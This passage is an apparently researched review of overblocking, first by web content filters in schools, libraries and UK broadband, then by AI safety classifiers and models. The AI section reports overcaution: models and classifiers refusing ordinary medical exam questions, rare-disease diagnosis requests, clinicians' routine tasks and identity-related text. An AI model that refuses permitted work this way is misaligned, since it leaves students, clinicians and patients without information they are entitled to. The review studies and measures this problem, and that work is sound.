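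Most of the health pages that the judges listed were unrelated to sexual health. Websense blocked a cancer treatment centre in Louisiana as "Sex". N2H2 blocked a support group for amputees as pornography, and all four filters blocked a site about bad breath. N2H2 also blocked a guide to allergies, perhaps because its domain name sounded pornographic. Edelman had switched on N2H2's exception for medical pages, but it evidently did not cover the support group or the allergy guide. Such an exception can only work if the vendor has recognised the page as medical.

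The filters Edelman tested differed in what they blocked, much as those in the JAMA study had. According to the ACLU document, N2H2 blocked 4,961 of the 6,777 pages and SmartFilter only 1,590, and just 398 were blocked by all four filters. Edelman was collecting examples, and he added and excluded some sites at the request of the challengers' lawyers, so his totals can't give an overblocking rate for the web or for health pages.

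Edelman published the list in October 2001 and tested it again early the next year. Websense still blocked 76 percent of the pages it had blocked before and N2H2 still blocked 55 percent, but Cyber Patrol blocked only 7 percent. Edelman's records showed that someone at Cyber Patrol's maker had visited his site. The judges inferred that the company had in effect admitted to 6,302 wrong blocks, or 93 percent of the list. That figure can't be right, because Cyber Patrol had blocked only 1,982 of the pages to begin with. The implied admission covers about 1,840 pages, the number it unblocked.

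The judges struck down the part of the Act that applied to libraries, and the Supreme Court restored it in 2003.

### Stark's test of 15 configurations

The judges in the library case also reasoned that a filter that catches more pornography must overblock more. Stark later tested 15 configurations of home and institutional filters, so we can check this claim across products. The rates below, from *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering*, are for ordinary search results.

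| Filter | Catch rate for adult results | Overblock rate for clean results |
|---|---|---|
| AOL Mature Teen | 93.8% | 12.5% |
| 8e6 | 92.7% | 7.5% |
| SafeEyes | 86.3% | 1.9% |
| McAfee Young Teen | 85.8% | 20.7% |
| CyberPatrol Custom | 65.4% | 0.4% |
| Norton Default | 57.9% | 0.8% |

Some filters handled the trade-off between catching adult content and overblocking far better than others. McAfee and SafeEyes caught almost the same share of adult results, but McAfee blocked eleven times as many clean ones. A school that switched from McAfee to SafeEyes could have reduced its overblocking with almost no change in the share of adult results it caught. As in the JAMA test, making a single product stricter could achieve very little. Moving from MSN's "Pornography" setting to its "Teen" setting raised the catch rate from 78.6 to 79.2 percent and the overblock rate from 4.4 to 5.8 percent.

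Norton's catch rate of 58 percent is far below the 87 percent average for the JAMA filters at their least restrictive settings. The two studies tested different products on different pages. Richardson and colleagues found most of their pornography with six pornographic search terms, which would tend to bring up popular sites that the vendors already knew. Stark's overblock rates don't contradict the much higher JAMA rates for condoms and safe sex, because his exclude pages that mention sex.

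### Magazine and laboratory tests

Few of the other tests from these years support a reliable rate. Stark reviewed six that the opposing expert had cited and classed most as convenience samples, meaning the testers used whatever pages were easy to collect. One of the six, by NetAlert in 2001, used at most 30 web pages.

*Consumer Reports* tested six filters and AOL's parental controls in 2001. Most failed to block one in five objectionable sites, according to the Student Press Law Center's *Filter face-off* (2001). AOL's setting for young teenagers did best, letting through only one inappropriate site in full, apparently because it opened only sites on an approved list. Such a list will also block most of the web's health information.

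The EFF's 2003 test of school filters is more useful for its explanations than for the rates it reports for health pages. SurfControl had labelled a guide to punctuation "Adult/Sexually Explicit", and the EFF researchers wondered whether the word "period" had triggered the label. If so, the same fault would affect pages about menstruation, and nobody could defend those blocks as a strict reading of the category.

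Product rankings continued after that, but companies could decline to take part, and those that expected to do badly had good reason to. NetFamilyNews' *latest trends in web filtering* reported that testers invited 20 companies to one later comparison and only nine agreed.

### Blocked sites and unanswered questions

All of these tests count pages or sites, but someone who meets a block usually wants an answer rather than a particular page. Richardson and colleagues did not study whether the unblocked sites had the same information as the blocked ones, how good that information was, or what teenagers do after a block. If a filter blocks half of the results for "condoms", about five in a list of ten still open, and any one of them may explain how to use a condom. For a general question like that, the overblock rate probably exaggerates the harm.

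A test that gives every blocked page the same weight can understate the harm when the question is specific or urgent. Michael McGee of Planned Parenthood gave Women's eNews the example of a girl looking for emergency contraception, who may not find what she needs in time to prevent a pregnancy. The test would count her blocked page the same as that of a pupil who loses one of six similar leaflets on herpes. Richardson worried most about people with no internet access at home, who are also at higher risk of some of the illnesses they might want to look up. She told reporters it was not clear that all of them would find the information another way.

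The percentages are also more than twenty years old, and the products have changed since. For example, SmartFilter's maker bought N2H2 in 2003 and merged the two companies' databases. The problem seems to have lasted, though. *Parents' Survey* (Tutor, 2025), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, mainly criticises filters for missing obscene material, but it also says they can over-filter information on medical treatment, drugs and alcohol, and relationships. A school that wants to know how often its current filter does this would have to rerun the searches with the filter on the school's own settings.

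## Records and surveys of filters in schools and homes

Researchers chose the filter settings in the laboratory tests, but what pupils and families lose access to depends on the settings that schools, parents and broadband companies choose. Evidence of that loss comes from filter logs, tests over ordinary internet connections, and surveys.

### What school filters blocked

For its 2024 investigation, The Markup asked 26 school districts in 14 states for records of what their filters had blocked. It usually requested a month of blocked websites, with the filter's label for each site and the number of times users had tried to open it. Fifteen of the districts had banned the most books in the 2022–23 school year, according to The Markup's *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools*, and eight more used iboss, a filter that produces a convenient report. The sample therefore doesn't represent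 American schools in general.

Ten districts refused to release records, nine of them on cybersecurity grounds. Of the 16 that sent records, eight gave only the categories of the blocked sites, three gave only the addresses, and five gave both. A reader could check whether a category suited the site only for those five districts.

Eight of the 13 blocked sites labelled "sex education" or "abortion", and nine blocked sites labelled "health" or "health sites". Five districts are on both lists, so 12 of the 13 blocked at least one of these categories. The exception was Forsyth County, Georgia. (The main article reported that only a handful of districts blocked sex education sites. The count of eight is probably higher because it includes abortion.)

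A category appears in the log if the filter blocked it for anybody, so some of those 12 districts may have let older pupils or staff through. But the count can also miss pupils who were blocked from the same information under another category. Maya Perez, a high-school senior in Fort Worth, Texas, told The Markup that page after page was blocked when she researched abortion access for a presentation. The two days of records that Fort Worth released don't include "abortion" among the blocked categories, but they show that the filter blocked education sites about 3,800 times and news sites 648 times. Perez may have been trying to open pages like those.

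Forsyth blocked a relatively narrow set of categories, but its filter still blocked YouTube videos about Picasso, a physics lesson and children's songs about the seasons. In Manatee County, Florida, the filter blocks sex education sites for staff as well as pupils. The Markup's *Online censorship in schools leaves teachers in the lurch too* (2024) describes a class that could not read Emily Dickinson's letters on the Internet Archive because the district blocked the whole site, including its 44 million digitised books and texts.

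### Rockwood's tiers

Rockwood's filter, ContentKeeper, has a "human sexuality" category, which the district blocks for every grade, with exceptions for older pupils. Almost 50 sites appeared in the log under that label, none of which hosted pornographic images. They included advocacy groups, dating sites and entertainment news for LGBTQ+ readers.

The Rockwood district's filter log listed two charities for LGBTQ+ young people, the Trevor Project and It Gets Better, under the label "High School Allowed". Staff had made these exceptions after individual requests. The label meant that the filter still blocked a site for younger pupils, guests on the network, or both. Older pupils can open the Trevor Project's site and younger ones can't, but a reader who didn't know what the label meant would conclude that Rockwood blocked the suicide-prevention charity for all its pupils.

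Grace Steldt was in eighth grade, and so subject to the middle-school block, when she chose trans rights for a research project. She did much of the work on her phone. One of her teachers had a poster about The Trevor Project on the classroom wall, but pupils could not open its site on the school network. The charity's estimates of suicide attempts start at age 13, about the age of an eighth-grader, so the block affects some of the people the charity is trying to reach.

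Guests have the strictest settings. The logs from Rockwood and Manatee included blocks on cdc.gov, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention site, as well as a dictionary and a government site about bullying. Technology staff in both districts said their filters blocked such sites only for guests, such as adults at a school event or pupils visiting for a competition. The Markup could not tell from the logs what kind of user had been blocked, so it checked with the districts and their pupils before reporting that pupils could not reach a site. The guest setting still affects people with ordinary reasons to use the web. One pupil said he faced heavier blocking when he tried to do homework at debate tournaments at other schools.

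### What British home and phone filters blocked

Open Rights Group published a much larger test in April 2019 with Top10VPN, a site that reviews virtual private networks (VPNs). Both had an interest in the result, since Open Rights Group campaigns against default filtering and people use VPNs to get around filters. Software from the group's Blocked project requested websites over a filtered and an unfiltered line from each provider and recorded when a block notice came back.

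The project tested more than 35 million sites across 15 broadband and mobile services and found over 760,000 that at least one of them blocked. That is about 2 percent, but many of those sites will have been pornography that the filters were meant to block. To find likely mistakes, Open Rights Group searched the blocked sites by keyword and checked the results for some subjects by hand. These were the counts in early 2019:

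| Type of site | Blocked sites found | Still blocked | Current blocks, all providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with addiction | 185 | 91 | 287 |
| Counselling and mental health | 112 | 77 | 191 |
| LGBTQ+ | 114 | 39 | 121 |
| Help for victims of domestic or sexual abuse | 59 | 14 | 42 |

The last column counts a site once for every provider that blocked it. The drop from the first column to the second overstates how many mistakes the providers had fixed, because the first column includes sites that only BT's "Strict" setting blocked and the second does not. The true number of wrong blocks was probably higher than any of these counts, because the keyword searches missed some sites and the project could not retest everything regularly.

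Sky, Three and EE blocked the site of Michael Stock, a sex and relationship therapist. Some of his clients fear they will commit a sexual offence and want help before they do. Stock said it can take someone up to three years to contact a therapist like him, and that a blocked page could put them off for a long time.

The providers told Open Rights Group that they misclassified only 0.01 percent of sites, which for BT would be about 2,300 of the 23 million sites tested. Even if all of those were wrong blocks, they would make up less than 1 percent of the 284,000 sites BT blocked. That is a lower share than any of the experts found in the American library case, which is one reason to doubt the providers' figure. An error rate of 0.01 percent would also mean about 9,200 mistakes across the four big broadband companies, but a keyword search for wedding businesses alone found 3,739 current blocks.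 Nobody checked those results individually, and they include mobile networks, so they don't disprove the figure. Still, it would be surprising if wedding sites accounted for such a large share of the errors.

### What happened to complaints

The Blocked project also forwards complaints to providers. Between 2017 and March 2019 it sent 1,881 complaints about 857 sites, and providers unblocked the site in 1,367 cases. Each complaint concerned one site at one provider, so a site that three providers unblocked counts three times. Open Rights Group counted a complaint as successful if the site was unblocked, even if the provider never replied. Some providers shared a supplier, so a complaint to one could also get the site unblocked at another.

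Of the 1,072 complaints from 2018, 294 (27 percent) were still unresolved in March 2019. More than half of those (153) concerned sites that the provider's policy did not cover. Providers took an average of eight days to reply in 2018, and Vodafone took 21. The average excludes TalkTalk and Plusnet, because the project had logged no replies from them, and O2, which wrote to users directly.

Before the project published these figures, official reporting had suggested a much smaller problem. A government-backed working group on overblocking reported in 2015 that no website owner had used the email address provided for complaints. But most owners had no reason to suspect that a filter was blocking their site, and many of those who contacted Open Rights Group had found out by accident.

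In American schools, too, a low number of complaints is weak evidence of a low number of mistakes if people can't complain or don't know that they can. Ten of the 16 districts had no way for pupils to appeal against a block, and three others took pupils' requests only through a teacher. Scott Hansen, chief technology officer of Manatee, one of the ten, told The Markup that the popular filters now categorise sites well and that few teachers ask him to unblock anything. He may be right about the filters, but the small number of requests doesn't show that he is.

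### Wrong labels and broad categories

The complaints also help distinguish sites the filter mislabelled from sites it labelled correctly under a category the provider chose to block. A provider will usually unblock a site if the filter's supplier agrees that the label was wrong, but a complaint will usually fail if the label was right and the category is very wide.

| Type of site | Sites reported | Later unblocked | Share unblocked |
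|---|---|---|---|
| Weddings and wedding photographers | 44 | 40 | 91% |
| Advice on drugs, alcohol and abuse | 52 | 44 | 85% |
| Counselling, support and mental health | 122 | 98 | 80% |
| Health | 25 | 19 | 76% |
| LGBTQ+ | 40 | 27 | 68% |
| Cannabidiol (CBD) and hemp products | 21 | 8 | 38% |
| Alcohol-related sites that sell none online | 36 | 8 | 22% |
| Pornography and escorts | 40 | 1 | 3% |

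On this evidence, most of the blocks on drug advice and counselling came from mislabelling, and better classification would have prevented them. Most of the blocks on pubs and breweries occurred because the supplier had correctly labelled the sites as being about alcohol and the provider blocked that category. Blocks on sellers of CBD, a legal cannabis extract, fall somewhere between these cases, because some providers treated CBD as a health product and others as a drug.

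The method is rough because the people who review complaints also make mistakes. One provider insisted that Feeld, a dating app for polyamorous couples, was "pornography", although the site contained none. Another unblocked The Suicide Project, where people share suicidal feelings and reasons to live, after its supplier relabelled the site "Leisure & Recreation". Unblocking the site was probably right, but the new label was no better than the old one.

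Mobile networks provide a cleaner test of labelling because all four had agreed to follow the same rules, drawn up by the British Board of Film Classification. Of the roughly 174,000 sites that at least one network blocked, 58 percent were open on at least one other. At least one network had therefore wrongly blocked or wrongly allowed each of these sites. The comparison can't show which error occurred, but the networks' choice of categories can't explain the difference.

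In schools, many of the disputed blocks came from districts' choices about which categories to block. "Human sexuality" is a reasonable label for The Trevor Project, so a more accurate filter would not have helped Rockwood's eighth-graders. Seattle's filter has a category that also covers LGBTQ+ advocacy, but the district was not blocking it in the March records The Markup examined. The Katy district in Texas, which uses the same filter as Rockwood, blocked "human sexuality" until a student, Cameron Samuels, challenged the policy. The school board then opened the whole category to high-school pupils without relabeling any sites.

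Filter companies also affect what gets blocked by choosing which categories to offer. iboss and Lightspeed removed their LGBTQ+ categories after an ACLU campaign that began in 2011. The ACLU also sued the Camdenton district in Missouri and won, because the district's filter blocked sites supportive of LGBTQ+ people but allowed hostile ones. A block can therefore be unlawful even when the filter has labeled the site accurately. Rockwood, 150 miles away, had the same imbalance when The Markup investigated, and its chief information officer said he had not heard of the Camdenton case.

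### What pupils, teachers and parents reported

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) surveys American pupils, parents and teachers about school technology. *Out of Step* (2025) draws on online surveys that CDT ran between June and August 2024, including one of 1,316 pupils in grades 9 to 12. About 70 percent of both teachers and pupils said filters get in the way of completing assignments, as The Markup reported in January 2025. About a third of pupils thought filters were more likely to block content about immigrants. Black and Latino pupils were more likely than others to say that filters were more likely to block content about people of colour.

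In the 2023 survey, nearly three-quarters of pupils and 57 percent of teachers said that filters make assignments harder. The samples were 1,029 pupils and 1,005 teachers, according to LAist. Pupils' answers barely changed in 2024, but the share of teachers rose to about 70 percent. With a sample of that size, chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise. Filters may have become stricter, or teachers may have grown more aware of the problem. CDT also added questions on filtering in 2024, partly in response to The Markup's investigation, which could have affected the answers.

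The 2023 survey also suggested that filtering hinders poorer pupils more. In schools with high poverty, 62 percent of teachers said filtering can make assignments harder, compared with 50 percent in other schools. The gap could mean that high-poverty schools block more, or that their pupils have fewer other ways to get online. Education Week (2023) reported that LGBTQ+ pupils were more likely than others to find that filters blocked useful information. It also reported that about a third of teachers thought filters were more likely to block content about LGBTQ+ people and race.

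These answers describe what people experienced, so they can't show why a site was blocked. Aleeza Siddique, a 15-year-old in California, told The Markup that every link her Spanish teacher had chosen from the broadcaster Telemundo led to a picture of a padlock, and the class lost its planned lesson. Neither she nor a survey researcher could tell from the padlock whether the vendor had mislabelled Telemundo or the school had decided to block television sites.

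Three-quarters of teachers in the 2024 survey said that pupils use workarounds to reach the unfiltered web. Mader (2026), in *Schools are trying to block children from accessing dangerous content and games*, reported that pupils were still getting around schools' blocks that July. Elizabeth Laird, CDT's lead author, questioned whether filters do more harm than good if pupils can bypass them so easily. The survey doesn't settle that question because it doesn't show how many pupils use workarounds or what they use them for. Brooke O'Dell, a Rockwood pupil, got past the filter to do her homework, by opening blocked PDFs on her phone and emailing them to her school laptop. A pupil without a phone or home internet would have had to do the homework without those PDFs.

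American parents who use filters at home are fairly positive about them. The Heritage Foundation (2025) commissioned the survey in Tutor's paper from the polling firm J.L. Partners, which questioned 1,001 parents who use content blockers. Tutor concluded that blockers are worth enabling, although they sometimes fail and children can disable or bypass them. The survey left out parents who had stopped using blockers, perhaps because of overblocking, and it didn't include children, who are most likely to run into a wrong block.

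### How this compares with the laboratory tests

Researchers can't calculate an overblock rate from The Markup's records, because the districts supplied records of blocked requests but not allowed ones. Together, the districts' filters logged more than 1.9 billion blocks in a month, but that total includes advertisements and images inside pages that otherwise opened. Complaints and surveys can't provide the rate either, because people choose which blocks to report and remember some better than others.

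Open Rights Group recorded the sites that filters allowed, so its data can set a rough upper limit on overblocking. BT's default setting blocked 1.2 percent of the sites tested, so even if every block was wrong, its overblock rate across all websites would have been only about 1.2 percent. We can infer little from this about sexual health or addiction sites, which are a tiny part of the web and are much more likely to be wrongly blocked.

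A small test by Open Rights Group comes closer to a real overblock rate. It checked about 9,000 websites of Scottish charities and found that at least one provider blocked around 50 of them, or 0.6 percent. The blocked sites included a Glasgow service for young women who had survived rape or sexual assault and a Dundee project for under-25s with questions about their sexuality. The 2002 laboratory study found that at least one product blocked 5 percent of health sites at the loosest setting. The lower Scottish figure is unsurprising because most charities have nothing to do with sex or drugs.

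About 70 percent of pupils complain about filters, although laboratory tests found that filters block only a few percent of health pages at moderate settings. One reason is that pupils open many pages. If a filter wrongly blocks 5 percent of the pages a pupil needs, and she opens 20 of them for a project, she has a 64 percent chance of hitting at least one block, assuming the blocks are independent. Many schools also block games, social media and video, which the 5 percent figure doesn't cover.

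Laboratory tests found that filters blocked about nine in ten pornographic sites, but Open Rights Group cites a 2017 Oxford Internet Institute study that found no convincing evidence that filters shield young adolescents from upsetting experiences online. These findings can both be true, because a home filter can block most pornographic sites on the family broadband without blocking a picture on a friend's phone or a post on a social network that the parents allow. The study also covered many kinds of upsetting experiences, and a pornography filter would not prevent all of them.

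## Controlled tests of AI classifiers on medical, drug and sexual health questions

The closest AI counterpart to the 2002 filter study is a July 2026 test of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released the month before. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of medical questions to Fable 5, two older Claude models (Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5. They counted refusals separately, whereas many medical evaluations count them as wrong answers.

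### Claude Fable 5 on medical questions

The questions are ordinary material from medical exams, research and diagnosis. Nobody chose them for being dangerous, so the refusal rates below approximate overblock rates.

| Question set | Content | Refused by Fable 5 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US medical licensing exam | 222 of 1,273 | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | 200 of 1,000 | 20.0% |
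| MedXpertQA Text | Specialist board exams | 305 of 2,450 | 12.4% |
| RareBench | Diagnosis of rare diseases | 1,115 of 1,122 | 99.4% |
| MedXpertQA MM | Specialist exams with images | 32 of 400 | 8.0% |
| PathVQA | Microscope images of tissue | 71 of 171 | 41.5% |
| VQA-RAD and SLAKE | Radiology images | 0 of 429 | 0% |

The other three models refused 0.0 to 0.4 percent of the questions in the first three sets and none in RareBench. Their highest refusal rate was 7 percent, by Opus 4.8 on SLAKE.

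Most of these refusals seem to come from a safety classifier rather than the model. Of the 305 refusals on MedXpertQA Text, 266 returned only a refusal code and no text, as if the question had been blocked before the model could answer. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning that the system had cut off. Anthropic's release notes describe a fallback to Opus 4.8, but the system listed Fable 5 as the responding model in all 1,945 refusals. Okonkwo and colleagues could not confirm from outside which safeguard was responsible. Anthropic describes its biology classifier as a guard against misuse such as pathogen design, which is very different from answering licensing exam questions.

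Most of the questions Fable 5 refused were about basic science. On MedQA, 92.3 percent of the refused questions came from Step 1, the preclinical part of the exam, compared with 45.1 percent of the questions it answered. Those shares imply that it refused about 30 percent of the Step 1 questions and 3 percent of the more clinical ones. On the specialist exams with images, it refused about 29 percent of basic science questions and 4 percent of the rest. Many of the refused questions described a patient but were about a mechanism, such as how an antibody is built or how a drug acts on a receptor. On these figures, the classifier would interfere with a medical student's work far more often than a ward doctor's.

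The blocks probably kept little information from anyone. Fable 5 refused or wrongly answered 258 MedQA questions, and all three other models answered 215 of them correctly.

### The RareBench result

For RareBench, the researchers listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses. Their prompt described the model as a clinical decision support system assisting a specialist physician. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases. When the researchers resubmitted those 1,115 with a neutral prompt saying that a patient had these features, it answered 104 of them, or 9.3 percent.

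Stating a clinical role did not get the questions through, but it is less clear whether the role made blocking more likely. The neutral prompt removed the words "rare disease" as well as the role, and the researchers did not run the original prompt a second time, so some of the 104 might have got through on a second attempt even with the original prompt.

The paper also gives refusal rates for the four collections the cases came from, and attributes them to the original prompt. That must be a mistake, because the case counts add up to 1,115 and the refusals to 1,011, which are the totals for the neutral prompt.

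| Collection | Cases resubmitted | Still refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 99.7% | 2 |
| LIRICAL | 369 | 85.4% | 54 |
| HMS | 82 | 48.8% | 42 |
| MME | 40 | 85.0% | 6 |

When the rates are assigned to the right prompt, wording seems to matter more than Okonkwo and colleagues concluded. The neutral prompt rescued about half of the HMS cases, nearly all of them adult autoimmune diseases such as lupus, but only 2 of the 624 RAMEDIS cases, which are largely severe inherited metabolic disorders in children. The researchers had mostly ruled out wording because the neutral prompt rescued so few cases overall.

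One possible reason is that a list of metabolic symptoms reads like biochemistry. The researchers looked for a link between refusals and this kind of content and found none, but they used the results from the original prompt. Fable 5 had refused almost everything under that prompt, so no feature of the cases could have made much difference.

### A small test on exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a smaller test from June 2026, covered subjects outside medicine. It used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam benchmark, with 15 from each of eight subjects.

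Fable 5's classifier blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. It also blocked 11 questions in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

Fifteen questions per subject are too few to show that the classifier is more likely to block school biology than virology. If the true block rates were equal, a gap this large would still appear about one time in ten. The result does suggest that the classifier was no less likely to block school biology than virology, the subject it was presumably meant to screen. The virology questions also came from an exam, so those 11 blocks were overblocking too.

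The 53 percent rate for college medicine is about three times the MedQA rate. The two tests used different questions, and the June test sent its questions through Claude Code, a programming tool, while Okonkwo and colleagues used Anthropic's developer interface. Anthropic has also narrowed the classifier since launch, so all of these rates may be out of date.

Refusal rates vary across models at least as much as blocking rates varied across web filters. In *RefusalBench* (2026), refusal rates on identical biology prompts ranged from 0.6 percent for three models, including Llama 3.3 70B, to 94.9 percent for Kimi K2.6. Some of those prompts were about research with dangerous uses, so not every refusal was a mistake.

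### Mental health conversations

Refusals were much rarer in a test on mental health published in August 2026. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran 20 models on 610 mental health conversations from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 invented health conversations that OpenAI released. Fable 5 refused 3 conversations (0.5 percent), Anthropic's Opus 5 refused 10 (1.6 percent), and the other 18 models refused none.

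These rates don't show that Anthropic had fixed the problem, because the tasks are so different. People asking about anxiety or a new baby rarely mention receptors or antibodies. Kimi K2.6 refused nearly all of the biology prompts in *RefusalBench* but none of the mental health conversations, where its answers got the highest score.

The three requests that Fable 5 refused were all about Alzheimer's disease, a topic about as close to biology as any in this set. One user, who said they were a geriatric psychiatrist, asked whether the evidence for a new protein marker was strong enough for standard practice. Another, who said they were a physician, asked whether microRNA markers, a kind of genetic signal, could reliably detect the disease before symptoms appear. The third asked for treatments backed by peer-reviewed studies. These questions would have been harmless from anyone, including people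 who aren't doctors.

Six of the ten requests that Opus 5 refused appear to come from clinicians. One clinician asked for a psychiatric evaluation template, and another asked the model to correct the grammar in a note about a patient's memory loss. A third was preparing a summary for a patient who took an opioid and a muscle relaxant and might also be given a sedative. This clinician asked the model to add definitions and warnings about the drugs' combined risk to breathing.

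The other four came from members of the public. One person wanted to stop taking an anxiety drug at once and thought it might be clonazepam, which can cause serious withdrawal if stopped abruptly. A cautious answer would be reasonable, but an empty reply leaves out the warning this person most needed. Neither model refused any of the 19 conversations that clinicians labelled as about suicide or self-harm.

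### Sexual health and drugs

The 2002 study counted how many pages on condoms and safe sex each filter blocked. Few studies have made comparable counts for AI classifiers. Researchers have more often graded chatbots' answers, as in a 2026 comparison of free chatbots described in SMSNA's *Study Looks into Which Free AI Chatbots Can Be Trusted*. Others have measured refusals on related tasks, usually without separating the main model's refusals from a classifier's blocks.

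*Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest match to a test of a school filter. It tested ChatGPT on a child's account with parental controls switched on and found that ChatGPT blocked harmless schoolwork, including anatomy homework. Overblocking was worst when a prompt contained a keyword from a sensitive category, even if its purpose was clearly educational. Parents received no notice of these blocks. The paper calls the overblocking common but gives no percentage for it, and another AI model wrote the original prompts, so they may not sound much like real children.

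Sexual content also caused refusals in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026). Researchers asked several models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence, and the models refused 44 percent of requests on average. Graphic accounts of violence were the main reason, but the models also often refused passages about sexual activity, which was one of the subjects of the original study. The researchers had identified themselves as such in their prompts, but this did not solve the problem.

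*Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had models fill in a survey on attitudes to abortion while playing 627 fictional women. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, refused for 8 to 10 percent of them, sometimes replying that it could not "promote" or "condone" abortion. No other model refused. Filling in a survey is very different from answering a question about how abortion pills work, so this result shows only that the word "abortion" can trigger a refusal in one model.

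Chatbots can also give harmful answers about abortion pills without blocking the question. Campaign for Accountability's *AI Chatbots Point Women to Unproven and Unethical “Abortion Pill Reversal”* describes a test in which chatbots answered women's questions but directed them to an anti-abortion hotline that promotes an unproven treatment. A test that counted only refusals would score those answers as successes.

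A chatbot may also refuse to answer because of company policy. According to *Sex, Abortion Are Taboo Topics For Meta Chatbots, Leaked Papers Show*, KFF Health News' summary of a Mother Jones report, leaked documents show that Meta barred its chatbot from discussing abortion with minors. Meta disputes the claims. If they are true, a more accurate classifier would not get a minor's question about abortion answered.

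The evidence on drugs is also indirect. In *Forbidden Science* (2025), Claude refused most of a set of scientific questions with possible harmful uses, while the open model Mistral tried to answer them all. Some were about fentanyl alternatives and the synthesis of designer drugs, where a refusal may well be right. Refusing those questions doesn't show whether a model would also refuse to give harm reduction advice, which makes drug use less dangerous, such as how to recognise an overdose.

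### Filters, classifiers and the word "gay"

The evidence on identity terms is stronger. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial services that websites use to detect hateful text, sending more than five million queries between March and August 2024. The rates below are for 50,000 online comments, half of them hateful.

| Service | Catch rate | Overblock rate |
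|---|---|---|
| Google Natural Language | 98.2% | 58.4% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 91.9% | 7.5% |
| Perspective (Google's Jigsaw unit) | 79.1% | 3.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 74.4% | 17.1% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 71.9% | 20.4% |

As with web filters, some products were better on both measures. Amazon's service caught more hateful comments than OpenAI's and flagged fewer harmless ones. The rates also depended on the text. On one set of short posts, each of the five services flagged between 41 and 77 percent of the harmless ones. A website could also change its rates by choosing a different threshold.

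Hartmann and colleagues compared pairs of sentences that differed only in the group they named. Changing the group to "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". In a separate analysis of wrongly flagged text, "gay" was among the five most influential words for four of the five services on at least one of two datasets, and "breast" was among the top five for Microsoft's service.

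The filters in the 2002 study also blocked some of the health sites found by searching for "gay". Those filters targeted pornography and the moderation services targeted hate speech, so the same word led to two different wrong labels. The newer experiment is better evidence that the word itself was responsible, because its paired sentences were otherwise identical, while health sites found with "gay" may differ from other health sites in many ways.

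A likely cause is how often the word appears in abuse. In one of the audit's datasets, 85 percent of the sentences containing neutral terms for minority groups were labelled as hate speech. A classifier trained on text like that can score well by treating the word as a sign of abuse. It will then make two errors that Hartmann and colleagues found, flagging gay people who talk about themselves and missing abuse that avoids the word.

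Sexual vocabulary may work in a similar way. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared the verdicts of AI safety classifiers with those of a blocklist that rejects any text containing certain sexual words. Agreement ranged from 0.25 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some agreement is expected because text with sexual words often is sexual, and the scores are too low for the classifiers to be simply matching words. But the classifiers' verdicts partly match those of a method known to suppress sex educators' work.

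Newer models may be less sensitive to identity. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 open models to take on identities such as "a Black person" and then rate how offensive a text was. Llama2-13B refused 87 percent of the time, and the later Llama3.2-3B 0.1 percent. But Google's second-generation Gemma models refused more often than the first generation.

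The evidence from medical questions is more limited. *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* (Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 38 medical prompts, most of them in pairs with and without an LGBTQIA+ term. Claude 3 Haiku refused 3 of the 21 prompts with a term and none of the 17 without. If the terms had no effect, all three refusals would still be for prompts with a term about one time in six.

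### A self-harm classifier outside its training data

A classifier can also do well in testing and badly in use because the text it classifies in use is different. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, trained a self-harm classifier on posts from two Reddit forums, one about suicide and one for teenagers. They then ran it on 20,000 prompts and answers from the logs of AI models in internal use.

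| Test | Catch rate | Overblock rate | Wrong share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 96% | 1.8% | 2% |
| AI logs | 36% | 0.4% | 70% |
| AI logs, after retraining | 93% | 0.1% | 18% |

On the logs, the classifier missed most of the self-harm text, and most of what it flagged was harmless. It flagged a smaller share of harmless text than it had on Reddit, but a larger share of its flags were wrong because self-harm was so rare in the logs. The percentages work out to about 89 self-harm cases in the 20,000, whereas about half of the Reddit posts came from the suicide forum.

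Wording was another cause of the drop in the catch rate. When Zhang and Ren had a program reword the Reddit posts, the catch rate fell from 96 to 70 percent, although the meaning had barely changed. The classifier had apparently learned how people write on Reddit as well as what they write about.

To repair the classifier, they collected harmless text that it had wrongly flagged in the logs and added this text to the training data as a third category. Some of the improvement may be specific to those logs, since the new training examples came from the same source. The test was also fairly easy, because it included only text on which all five human reviewers agreed.

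### Real users and real harm

Benchmark rates don't predict how often users will be blocked. Okonkwo and colleagues note that Anthropic reported blocks in under 5 percent of sessions, far below most of the rates they measured themselves. Both findings could be accurate, because few users ask licensing exam questions like those in the benchmarks.

Most of these tests also stop after one reply. HealthBench-Psych includes longer conversations, but their earlier turns are prewritten, so the test can't show whether a blocked person rephrases the question or gives up. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) surveyed 53 people, both users and mental health professionals, about refusals during mental health support. A survey can show what refusals were like for them, but not how often refusals happen.

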